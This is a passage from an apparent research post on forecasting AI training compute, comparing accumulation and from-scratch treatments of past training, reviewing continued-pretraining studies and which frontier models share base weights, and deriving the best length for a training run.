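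Cotra and Denain estimate that log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year before the 2026 bend in OpenAI's pretraining results and by about 0.156 a year after it. The decline became about seven times as fast, but the growth rate of compute or software did not necessarily rise by the same factor. Converting a fall in error into effective compute requires a scaling law for that particular test, and OpenAI plotted its results by date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better algorithms.

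The measurements may also be unreliable, because OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of data and may not have corrected for a change in how the models divide text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so the later improvement may partly be the catch-up that gw described.

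If training compute has started to grow faster, the carry-over ratio is now smaller. At tenfold growth, it would be 2.3 for three-month runs, and an accumulation model calibrated at fivefold growth would give dates about six weeks too late.

### When growth slows

A slowdown causes the opposite error, which can be much larger. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year and then stays constant, again with no improvement in algorithms. The table measures training in years of computation at the final rate.

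| Years after growth stops | Accumulated training | Latest three-month run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 0.25 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 0.25 | 22.5 |

When the chip supply stops growing, the latest training run still grows slightly for three months, until it no longer includes any time from before the supply leveled off. After that it stays the same size, while the accumulated total keeps rising. In the GATE example where each doubling of training automates another 7.5% of tasks, five years of training at a constant rate would automate another 24% of tasks if training accumulates, but only 2% if each model is trained from scratch.

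Calibration doesn't help here, because the forecaster would have fitted the model when the ratio was 3.0. If developers do start each model from scratch, the accumulation model's forecast is too early, and the error grows with every year of constant compute. (If they manage to keep all the value of old training, the from-scratch forecast is too late instead.)

If compute growth slows but doesn't stop, the accumulation forecast's error levels off. If growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the ratio for three-month runs rises from 3.0 to 4.9, with most of the rise in the first two years, and the forecast ends up about six months too early. If growth falls to 1.5-fold, the forecast ends up about three years too early, but the ratio takes much longer to settle.

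Training compute can even fall from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An accumulation model would have added GPT-5's training compute to GPT-4.5's and shown an increase.

Compute growth has to slow at some point in GATE's simulations, which typically cover 80 years. If training runs grew fivefold a year from the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, then after about 16 years a single run would need all the compute that GATE's waste-heat limit allows, 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. AI may already be able to do every task by the time growth slows.

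### Adding software progress

Better algorithms reduce the importance of old training, which an accumulation model still counts at its old efficiency. Let q be the growth rate of physical training compute and s the growth rate of software efficiency. The effective compute added each year then grows at q + s, and the accumulated total is

accumulation = S(T) × Q(T) / (q + s)

An instant-upgrade model that also keeps all past training would value every FLOP at today's efficiency:

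instant-upgrade with all past training = S(T) × Q(T) / q

The instant-upgrade total is larger by a factor of (q + s)/q. At fivefold compute growth and tenfold software progress, this is (1.61 + 2.30)/1.61, or about 2.4. With the 2.8-fold software progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, it is about 1.6. Like the carry-over ratio, the factor is constant under steady growth and rises when compute growth slows. At 1.5-fold compute growth and tenfold software progress it is 6.7, because more of the physical compute is old, and old compute gains more from being revalued.

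The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model count only one run's compute, but they value all of it at the current software level. GATE accumulates compute from all past training and values it at the software level when it was used. These differences partly cancel out. If compute grows fivefold a year and software improves tenfold a year, accumulation includes 3.0 times as many FLOP as a three-month run but values them 2.4 times lower on average, so the accumulated total is only about 1.2 times the instant-upgrade figure. The two are about equal for a four-month run, and the instant-upgrade figure is almost twice as large for a one-year run. At current growth rates, which method gives the earlier date before calibration therefore depends on how long the forecaster thinks a run takes.

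With the older algorithms of a from-scratch run included, the ratio of accumulated training to the run is

accumulation / from-scratch = e^(sL) × q / ((q + s) × (1 − e^(−qL)))

As q approaches zero, this approaches e^(sL)/(sL), which is finite as long as software keeps improving, so the error no longer grows without limit as it did in the earlier example. The next table shows what happens when compute growth falls from fivefold to nothing, with three-month runs and steady software progress. The last column gives the eventual error in an accumulation forecast calibrated before the slowdown, if developers train from scratch.

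| Software progress per year | Ratio before the slowdown | Ratio long after it | Forecast too early by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.2 | 3.1 | Less than 2 months |
| 2.8-fold | 2.4 | 5.0 | About 9 months |
| 1.9-fold | 2.5 | 7.4 | About 20 months |
| None | 3.0 | Rises without limit | An ever-growing amount |

Calibration absorbs a fixed retraining delay, as it does in the AI Futures Model, so an instant-upgrade model of a single run would differ from the accumulation model by the same number of months. If chips become scarce but algorithms keep improving tenfold a year, GATE's treatment of old training makes little difference to its forecast dates. It matters much more if software also improves slowly or reaches GATE's ceiling. The accumulated total would then keep rising, and AI would keep automating new tasks, even without more chips or better algorithms.

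## Whether new models can be, and are, built on old weights

The carry-over ratio assumes that old training keeps its full value, but that value is mostly stored in a set of weights. A developer can recover it only by training those weights further or by using the old model to help train a new one. Further training of the same network works fairly well with some care. It is much harder when the network changes, which is one reason developers still train some models from scratch.

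### How continued training works

A developer who resumes training an old model must first choose a learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually raise the rate at the start of a run and then lower it gradually so that the weights settle. A model that resumes at the final rate barely learns from new data, so the developer has to raise the rate again, or "re-warm" the model. The larger updates also disturb what the model learned earlier. In an early study of language models, Gupta and colleagues found in 2023 that re-warming at first made predictions worse on both old and new text. With more training, the model predicted the new text better than one trained from scratch.

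A developer that plans ahead can avoid some of this disturbance. In a "warmup-stable-decay" schedule, one of several that Raschka has compared, the learning rate stays high for most of the run and falls only near the end. The developer saves a checkpoint just before the fall, then finishes the run to get a usable model. When it later resumes training from the saved checkpoint, it has to repeat only the final stretch.

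Developers must also choose what data to train on. If the model sees only new text, the updates gradually overwrite older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *When to Review* (2026), this can damage broad abilities such as reasoning as well as the recall of particular facts. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the old data back in. Replay works with any network design, but if a fifth of the text is old, a fifth of the new computation goes to preserving what the model already had. The accumulation formula has no term for this. Most replay methods also pick old examples uniformly, so they use computation on material that the model would have remembered anyway. *When to Review* proposes tracking each example and repeating the ones that the model is likely to forget, a schedule borrowed from flashcard software.

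Even with the right data, a network that has trained for a long time may learn new material more slowly than a fresh one. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Unlike with forgetting, the old knowledge may be intact, but the weights have reached a state where further updates achieve less.

### How much computation it saves

In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) measured the saving directly, using small image classifiers. They did not count the old model's training, and they let the new training use all the old data. In their main experiment, a network had learned to recognise 70 of the 100 classes in a standard image dataset, and the other 30 then became available. They compared continuing from the old weights with starting from scratch on all 100 classes, counting the updates each needed to reach the from-scratch network's final accuracy.

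Simply continuing saved nothing. The continued network peaked at 65.3% accuracy, against 65.9% for the one trained from scratch, and learned no faster. Verwimp and colleagues then made four changes:

- They multiplied the old weights by 0.4 and added a little random noise, a method called "shrink and perturb", to restore plasticity.
- They penalised the network for moving far from its initial random weights.
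- They showed the easiest tenth and the hardest tenth of the old examples only a tenth as often as the rest.
- They lowered the learning rate sooner, since the network had less left to learn.

With these changes, the continued network used 2.7 times less computation to match the result of training from scratch. Reusing the old weights therefore saved about 63% of the computation (1 − 1/2.7).

The saving shrank as the share of new classes grew. The fastest schedule needed 4.5 times less computation than an improved from-scratch network when 10 of the 100 classes were new, and 4.3 times less when 30 were. When 50 or 70 were new, it never quite matched the from-scratch network, although slower schedules still saved some computation. A frontier developer whose next run is several times larger than the last is closer to the case with 50 or 70 new classes.

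Another of their experiments resembles a small-scale accumulation model. A network began with 50 classes and received five more in each of ten rounds. In every round it matched a network trained from scratch on all the classes so far while using less computation, and the saving grew each round. By the end, the continued network had gone through more updates than any single from-scratch network, but far fewer than all of them together. Its design never changed, and each addition was small.

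Continued training saves a similar share of computation for language models. *TiC-LM* (2025) gave models 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, one at a time. Models that trained only on the newest snapshot forgot much of the older ones. Models that also trained on a fixed share of old data, with a learning rate that started slightly lower at each update, predicted text about as well as models periodically retrained from scratch and took 2.6 times less computation to train.

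More recently, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, took six finished open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters (weights) and trained them further on web pages from after their original data ended. None suffered catastrophic forgetting, and five became better at recalling older facts. How much a model gained depended on how saturated its first pretraining had been, which depended mainly on the amount of text per parameter.

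But the average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. The new training updated the models' knowledge without making them noticeably more or less capable. That is enough for a company that wants its chatbot to know about recent events, but not for an accumulation model, in which each additional unit of training is a step towards automating further tasks.

### Whether a model can keep learning indefinitely

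GATE's training total never resets, so loss of plasticity is a more serious problem for it than for a developer that continues a model once or twice. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on one language after another, and tested how well each could still learn Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence. This ability declined at every model size. The decline came later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than the number of parameters. The paper predicts that even large models will lose the ability to adapt efficiently after long enough training, whether or not the data change.

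If that pattern held for frontier models, making models bigger would not solve the problem. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and if the amount of text grows in proportion to size while resistance grows more slowly, a larger model would have the problem earlier in its training run. This is a long extrapolation, since frontier models have thousands of times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

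Old weights can still be useful after a model has lost some plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) continued training a language model from its best checkpoint and from two others, taken after 30,000 and 60,000 updates. Longer first-stage training made the model perform worse in the second stage, but replacing all the weights with random ones never gave a better result than keeping them. A partial reset, designed to restore plasticity while preserving most of what the network had learned, worked better than either. Total resets did well on images but badly on text, perhaps because the second stage was too short to relearn a language from scratch. A frontier developer with months of computation ahead has more time to relearn what a total reset erases.

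### What happens when the network changes

All these experiments kept the same network, but a new frontier model often has a different size, architecture or tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). Weights make sense only in relation to the network around them. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If the developer doubles both, the layer has four million weights, and three million of them have no counterpart in the old layer.

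One remedy is to grow the network. The developer can duplicate each unit in a layer and halve the weights that lead out of it, so that the two copies together have the same effect as the original. New layers can start with weights that make them add nothing. Until its first update, the enlarged network behaves exactly like the old one, and further training then uses the extra capacity. But identical copies receive identical updates, so the developer has to add noise or otherwise make them differ. A good small network also may not be a good starting point for a large one.

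A similar method converts a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, into a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them on each token. The developer copies part of each layer several times to make the experts and adds a router, a small component that selects which experts to use. At first the copies are identical and the router is untrained, so the conversion improves the model little until further training makes the experts specialise.

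Changing the tokeniser mainly affects the first and last layers, where the network has a separate list of numbers for each token. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, expanding the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. A developer can keep the lists for tokens that appear in both vocabularies, and start each new token's list as the average of the lists for the old tokens that spelled the same word. The developer can also keep the middle layers, but they need further training to adjust because they learned from text that was split differently.

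Some architectural changes don't require restarting training from scratch. In September 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave its V3 model an attention mechanism (the part of a network that relates tokens to one another) that needs less compute. It did this by training the existing weights on another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used in the original pretraining.

When an old model's weights don't fit a new model's design, developers can still use distillation, which trains the new model to reproduce the old one's answers or probabilities. Distillation works well for making smaller or cheaper models. It helps less at the frontier, where the new model is supposed to surpass the old one, as Barnett argued about kickstarting. Some developers also avoid it on principle. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch because it wanted capabilities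 to be "learned, not inherited". It acknowledges that distillation is faster, but argues that imitated intelligence is harder to steer.

Developers can also keep their datasets and reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and automatic graders on which models practise), which work with almost any network. In the small experiments by Patel and Han, better data accounted for about two thirds of the efficiency gains from 2019 to 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer that discards its weights can therefore keep a large part of its progress. Forecasting models already count this progress as software efficiency, so also treating it as carried-over training would count it twice.

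Synthetic data blurs the distinction between building on an old model and training from scratch. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. If it should, some old training carries over even when the new network starts with random weights. No developer publishes enough information to show how much carries over.

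### Which OpenAI models share a base

OpenAI's releases are the most discussed example, though outsiders have had to infer much of the history. Mid-training complicates the question because some people call its result a new base model even though the pretraining is old. In this stage, between pretraining and post-training, a developer trains the base model on carefully chosen or more recent data.

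GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, shows how this causes confusion. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as separate bases, but calls this a best guess. A forum discussion titled *4.1 is also based on the same base model as 4o* cites an interview in which an OpenAI developer said that the standard GPT-4.1 used an older pretrained model with new mid-training and post-training. The developer didn't name the older model, but it was probably GPT-4o's base. The smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, had different origins.

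An experiment also suggests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 started from the same weights. Researchers had one model write lists of numbers, then trained another on them to see whether it would pick up the first model's preference for a particular animal. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed the preference to each other, which was unusual for two different models.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a smaller base than GPT-4.5, the large model that OpenAI had released in February. Epoch AI gives several reasons why OpenAI didn't apply its new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 instead. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts huge numbers of tasks, which takes longer and costs more with a bigger model. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more training tasks, and it was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. So OpenAI set aside its largest pretraining run within months,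 although nothing had gone wrong with the weights. It may still have used GPT-4.5 to generate data for GPT-5.

The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, describes that model as the first since GPT-4.5 whose base OpenAI had completely retrained, which implies that GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 all relied on older pretraining. Thompson (2026), in *GPT-6*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 as "a new base" and "a new pre-train". On Thompson's list of release dates, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are 14 months apart, but from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 OpenAI released a new main version every seven or eight weeks on average.

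The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 don't fit this history perfectly. Mowshowitz points out that base-model loss began to improve with GPT-5.3, which came before the supposed new base. GPT-5.3 may have had a new base that OpenAI didn't advertise. Mid-training could also explain the improvement, because the test data come from OpenAI's own code, as Cotra and Denain note, and extra training on code could have lowered the loss without a new pretraining run.

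GPT-5.5's loss was also close to GPT-4.5's, so the new base did not predict text much better than the old large one. But GPT-5.5 generated tokens as quickly as GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web. A developer may train a new base from scratch to get a network that is cheaper to run and easier to post-train. A forecast based only on effective training compute would not account for that benefit.

Fresh pretraining may since have become more frequent. Thompson estimates that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra between about January and July 2026 and released it to partners on 3 September, a little over four months after GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. If Thompson's dates are right, the run began before GPT-5.5 finished training in March, so OpenAI was training two base models at once. gw, who puts five to six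 months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2, also suggests that several progressively larger runs may have overlapped. The 14-month gap before GPT-5.5 may therefore reflect OpenAI's failed attempts to scale up pretraining more than its preferred schedule.

### Other developers

DeepSeek reused one base model for a year. It pretrained V3 in late 2024 and built R1, a reasoning model, on it in January 2025. In August it trained the V3 base on another 840 billion tokens to make V3.1, then continued training from V3.1 to make V3.2, which has an attention mechanism that needs less compute.

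The clearest case of accumulation comes from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, which pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. To make Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, it trained the K2 base on about 15 trillion more, this time a mixture of images and text. That nearly doubled the training on a single set of weights, but the increase is small compared with the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute.

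Google says Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Anthropic generally doesn't disclose which Claude models share a base. Kaplan's published loss curve shows steady improvement in pretraining, but a lower loss can come from new weights or from more training on old ones.

| Release | Pretrained base | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Older, probably GPT-4o's | Developer interview and an experiment |
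| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 (August 2025 to March 2026) | Older, possibly with mid-training | Press report; the loss figures raise doubts |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | New | Statement by OpenAI's president |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Unclear | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Probably new | Outside estimate of training dates |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | New | Developer's statement |
| DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2 (2025) | V3's, with further training | Developer's reports |
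| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | K2's, with about as much training again | Developer's report |
| Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) | Olmo 3's | Developer's report |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | New | Developer's report |

The open developers in the table are better documented than the closed ones, but they also have less computing power and so more reason to reuse weights. Their record may therefore overstate how much reuse happens at the frontier.

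Developers also leave long intervals between new bases because they are cautious about large runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explaining that developers run many experiments to be sure of their algorithms before committing so much computation. The article also mentions a suspicion that xAI's Grok 4, despite a record amount of pretraining data, did no better than smaller rivals because it lacked their algorithmic improvements.

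### How compute is divided between pretraining and post-training

Until recently, post-training used so little compute that it hardly mattered whether developers had to repeat it. Epoch AI estimates that most language models used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. DeepSeek reports a larger gap for V3, with about 2.7 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as many.

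Reasoning models changed this from September 2024. Developers found that tripling post-training compute gained them at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less. Post-training DeepSeek's V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum comment, suggests that reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as pretraining for Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5, but neither company has published the figures. The comparison can also depend on whether compute is measured in chip time or FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than when pretraining.

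Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. Tripling it after that would double the whole training budget, so Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last not much more than a year from September 2025. It also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Our World in Data's estimate of training compute for GPT-6 Astra is the highest for any model, which fits that prediction.

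### A hybrid of fresh pretraining and continued post-training

*GATE*'s argument from iterative pipelines works well for models that share a base. DeepSeek and OpenAI both improved an existing base for months, and developers can pause reinforcement learning and resume it without losing progress. Thompson's timeline for GPT-6 Astra shows that reinforcement learning paused for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed.

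Training is not continuous between model families. GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4.5, so it could not contain that model's weights, and GPT-5.5 started from a new pretraining run, unlike the series of models before it. *GATE* would add together the compute from all of these models. Iterative pipelines therefore justify treating training as continuous for perhaps a year at a time. Over longer periods, the justification depends on compute growing quickly.

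Adding up FLOP also describes progress within a model family poorly. Epoch AI illustrates the gain from reasoning methods with two hypothetical models of equal ability. One uses $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. The other uses $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training. Simply adding the two stages gives the first model a total about nine times higher.

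A formula that multiplies the stages fits better:

C(t) = B_k × M_k(t)

B_k is the effective compute of the developer's k-th base model, calculated with the from-scratch formula. After pretraining ends, only mid-training can change it. M_k(t) is the factor by which post-training has increased that base's value by date t. It starts at 1 and rises in small steps as the developer trains further and releases new versions. When the next base is ready, B jumps and M resets to 1.

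Suppose a base model is worth 100 units and a year of post-training multiplies that by 10, so the best model is worth 1,000. The developer then pretrains a new base with five times the effective compute, worth 500. When pretraining ends, the new base is half as good as the model already in use. It catches up once post-training doubles its value, and it reaches 5,000 if the developer can repeat everything that worked before. Saved tasks, graders and data make repeating that work much faster than the original year of research.

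The hybrid combines parts of all three treatments. Each new base starts from scratch, with the algorithms of its time. An advance in post-training acts more like an instant upgrade, because it multiplies the value of pretraining the developer has already done and takes weeks of extra training instead of months. Long continuations such as Kimi K2.5 fit the accumulation treatment, as long as the developer keeps the same weights.

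The balance between them depends on how much post-training the developer has to repeat on a new base. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, repeating it adds almost nothing to the total. If it uses as much compute as pretraining, the developer has to redo half of the old model's training, and so has a much stronger reason to keep the old base longer or find a way to transfer what the model learned through reinforcement learning.

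## How long a separate run should last

A developer that trains a new base model from scratch has to decide when to begin. Starting early leaves more time to train before the planned release, while waiting lets the developer use better chips and algorithms. This tradeoff exists only when runs are separate. In an accumulation model, training never restarts, and in an instant-upgrade model, each new algorithm improves the result no matter when training began.

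### The simplest case

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues solved a version of this problem for scientists with a fixed budget for one computer in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. On that assumption, a calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's computers should start at once, while a longer one should wait until a new computer can do it in 26 months. For example, a scientist with a 41-month calculation could wait a year, buy a computer, and still finish about three months sooner than by starting immediately.

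An AI developer's problem is slightly different, because it usually wants the best possible model by a certain date. Suppose it buys all its chips and settles on its algorithms on the first day of the run. Each year that it waits, the effective compute it would get per day of training grows at a rate g. A run of length L that ends on date T then has an effective compute of

C = K × e^(g(T − L)) × L

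where K is a constant. The derivative with respect to L is K × e^(g(T − L)) × (1 − gL), which is zero when

L = 1/g

Starting a run of L days one day earlier lengthens it by a fraction 1/L. But if chips and algorithms together improve by a fraction g per day, the earlier start also makes every day of the run less productive by about g. Starting earlier therefore increases what the run achieves only if the run is shorter than about 1/g days. Over a run of that length, chips and algorithms improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The 26 months in the 1999 paper come from the same formula with a doubling time of 18 months, since 18/ln 2 is about 26.

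If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, for example because physical compute grows fivefold and software efficiency threefold, then g is ln 15, or 2.71 a year. The best length for a run is then 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months. If the chip supply is constant but software efficiency doubles every month, g is ln 2, or 0.69 a month, and the best length is about 44 days. Faster research therefore makes shorter runs worthwhile, which reduces the delay that retraining adds to a takeoff.

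A run moderately shorter or longer than the best length loses fairly little effective compute. A run half the best length still gets 82% of the maximum, and one twice the best length gets 74%, but one three times the best length gets only 41%.

Starting a run late can have little effect on progress, as a recent decision at Anthropic shows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's research continued, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast in which the pause delays dangerous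 capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The simple formula gives a similar answer. A developer whose best run length is 4.4 months, and which starts six weeks late but keeps its deadline, loses about 6% of its effective compute, or about eight days of progress at 15-fold growth.

### Epoch AI's scenarios

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI applied this reasoning to AI in *The longest training run* (2022). They estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years and that the compute used in large training runs doubled every 6.3 months. For algorithms, they used an older finding from image recognition of a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years. The best length for a run depends on which of these trends the calculation includes and on whether the developer can add chips during the run.

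| What improves over time | When the developer buys chips | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | At the start | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | At the start, then more as money arrives | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | At the start | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | At the start, then more as money arrives | No single rate | 10.2 months |
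| Chips and budgets | At the start | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | At the start | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The report's main estimate, that large runs would probably last less than 14 to 15 months, assumes that chips and algorithms improve while the budget stays fixed. Older copies give 2.5 months instead of 6.5 for the scenario with the shortest runs, because of an error that Epoch AI corrected in 2023.

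If algorithms don't improve, rising budgets shorten the best run length only when the developer has to spend all its money on the first day. A developer that can add chips later has no reason to delay the start until its budget grows. It still has a reason to wait for cheaper chips before spending the money it already has, so the best length goes back to 3.6 years.

In May 2026, Epoch AI added the 10.2-month scenario, in which the developer can add chips during the run but has to keep its original algorithms. The run is shorter than the 1.2 years for a fixed budget because the new chips also run the old algorithms, and the developer loses more by having chosen its algorithms early when more of the computation comes late in the run.

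Sevilla and colleagues thought most of their figures were too high. Algorithms for language models had probably improved faster than those for image recognition, and uncertainty about future progress makes committing to a long run risky. Long runs are also more prone to hardware failures and software bugs, which sometimes force a developer to discard a half-finished run. Renting chips instead of buying them favours even shorter runs.

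### Upgrading during a run

A developer with its own data centres may receive new chips throughout a run, whether or not it has waited to begin. The from-scratch formula already allows for this and fixes only the algorithms on the first day. If physical compute grows at a rate q and software efficiency at a rate s, the best length is

L = ln(1 + q/s) / q

With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in software efficiency, the formula gives 6.7 months, compared with 4.4 months when the developer has to choose its chips as well as its algorithms at the start. If the supply of chips is constant, the formula reduces to 1/s. As s approaches zero, the best length grows without limit, because a developer that expects no better algorithms has no reason to start again.

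The same thing happens if the developer can switch to better algorithms during the run without losing anything. Each day's computation then counts at that day's efficiency, so the total is

C = ∫ S(u) Q(u) du, for u from T − L to T

Starting earlier can only increase this total, so the developer should have started as early as possible and should never start again. This is the accumulation model. An accumulation model such as *GATE* therefore assumes that upgrading during a run has no downside.

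Commenters in the forum discussion of *The longest training run* agreed that developers can save a model and resume training on new hardware, but one explained why this may not work well. New chips often have more memory and run some kinds of arithmetic much faster, which changes the ideal size and shape of the network. An old model may leave some of the new memory unused, or become unstable when the developer switches to less precise arithmetic. The upgrade could also harm later training without anyone noticing.

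The commenter's best evidence was OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2. OpenAI changed the network and its training settings many times during one long run, then trained another version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% as much training to win 98% of its games against the old one. OpenAI could not have started with the final design, because it discovered that design during the long run. But the result suggests that a model upgraded repeatedly during training can be far worse than one trained from scratch for the same amount of time.

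The commenter thought that a developer might keep upgrading a single model indefinitely if chips stayed much the same and most progress came from data. Better settings might save about a third of the computation in a new run, but that would not justify repeating all the old training. After a major change in chips or network design, the developer would start a new run and adopt all the other improvements it had postponed. Progress could therefore become more uneven, even if the average rate stayed the same.

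### Whether developers plan this way

The 1/g rule gives the run length that makes best use of the developer's money, but developers may not choose run lengths that way. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post written during a 2023 research programme with mentors from Epoch AI, tested the theory on past runs. It started with a dataset of 746 runs, but only 95 had enough information for most of the analysis.

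The longest run in the data lasted six months and dated from 2019. That was longer than the post's strictest limit of 5.4 months, which used a newer estimate of algorithmic progress, but well within the other limits. The data fit the reasoning behind the theory much less well:

- The average run used a chip model that was 2.54 years old, which roughly halved the computing power the developer got for its money. For runs of more than 10^20 FLOP, the average age was three years.
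- If developers traded time against better chips, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs in the same year. The post found no such pattern, except in 2016, for which it had only four runs.
- Longer runs delivered much more computation per dollar, even among the larger ones, so most developers could have got more for their money by training for longer.

The last result is weaker than it looks. The post charged each run the full price of its chips, even if the run used them only briefly, so a longer run almost automatically got more computation per dollar. The result also shows only that most runs were shorter than the theoretical best, which is compatible with a theory about the maximum length.

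The post also questions two of the theory's assumptions. New chips arrive every year or two, not continuously, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware. Developers can also use or rent out their chips after a run ends, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the theory implies. Members of EleutherAI, an open AI research group, told the author that researchers generally don't plan around future hardware and algorithms because they find both too hard to predict. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware while training GPT-4 and that this made the run longer.

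The author was more than 95% confident that the theory did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, and 85% confident that this would remain true. But the post's own rough limit for runs before 2030, based on the longest run so far, was also about six months.

Sevilla and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that developers don't need to calculate the best length because those that train for much too long or too short will fall behind those that come close to it. This argument is stronger for large errors than small ones, since a run half the best length loses only 18%. An Epoch AI researcher later replied in a comment on *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected a limit of about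 a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving at recent rates.

This seems a reasonable way to use the theory. The evidence on old chips weakens the case for waiting for better hardware, but it has little bearing on waiting for better algorithms, which improve faster than hardware and account for most of g when budgets are fixed. Most runs in the dataset were also much smaller than today's frontier runs, whose developers have more money at stake.

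### When runs stop getting longer

Frontier runs have been approaching these limits. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025), Emberson and Edelman of Epoch AI studied 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release. They estimated that training time grew 1.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3- to 1.5-fold.

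They also updated the limit to 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months, by applying the 1/g rule with algorithms improving threefold a year and computing power per dollar improving 1.35-fold. Training runs following the trend would reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A model released in September 2026 would have trained for about seven months, which is close to Thompson's estimate for GPT-6 Astra's pretraining.

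The limit may be lower than 8.6 months. Emberson and Edelman left out rising budgets because they believed developers could add new chips during a run. But as the 10.2-month scenario shows, adding chips while keeping the old algorithms makes the best run shorter than it would be with a fixed budget. With their estimates and compute per day growing 3.6-fold a year, the 2026 formula gives a limit of about 6.7 months, which the trend would have reached around August 2026. With Epoch AI's more recent best guess of tenfold software progress a year and a fixed budget, the limit is 4.6 months, and some frontier runs are already longer than that.

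A related analysis on a preview version of Epoch AI's website gives a later date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that runs will keep getting longer until they last a year and then stop. It compares two trends:

- The actual training compute of frontier models grew 4.8-fold a year.
- The compute that the same hardware would have supplied in exactly one year grew 3.2-fold a year.

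The trends meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. If the limit were three years instead of one, they would meet in 2031. The second trend is less certain because only 19 of the 42 models had estimates of both compute and duration. About a year of the gap between May 2027 and March 2029 comes from using a 12-month limit instead of 8.6 months.

### What this means for forecasts of training compute

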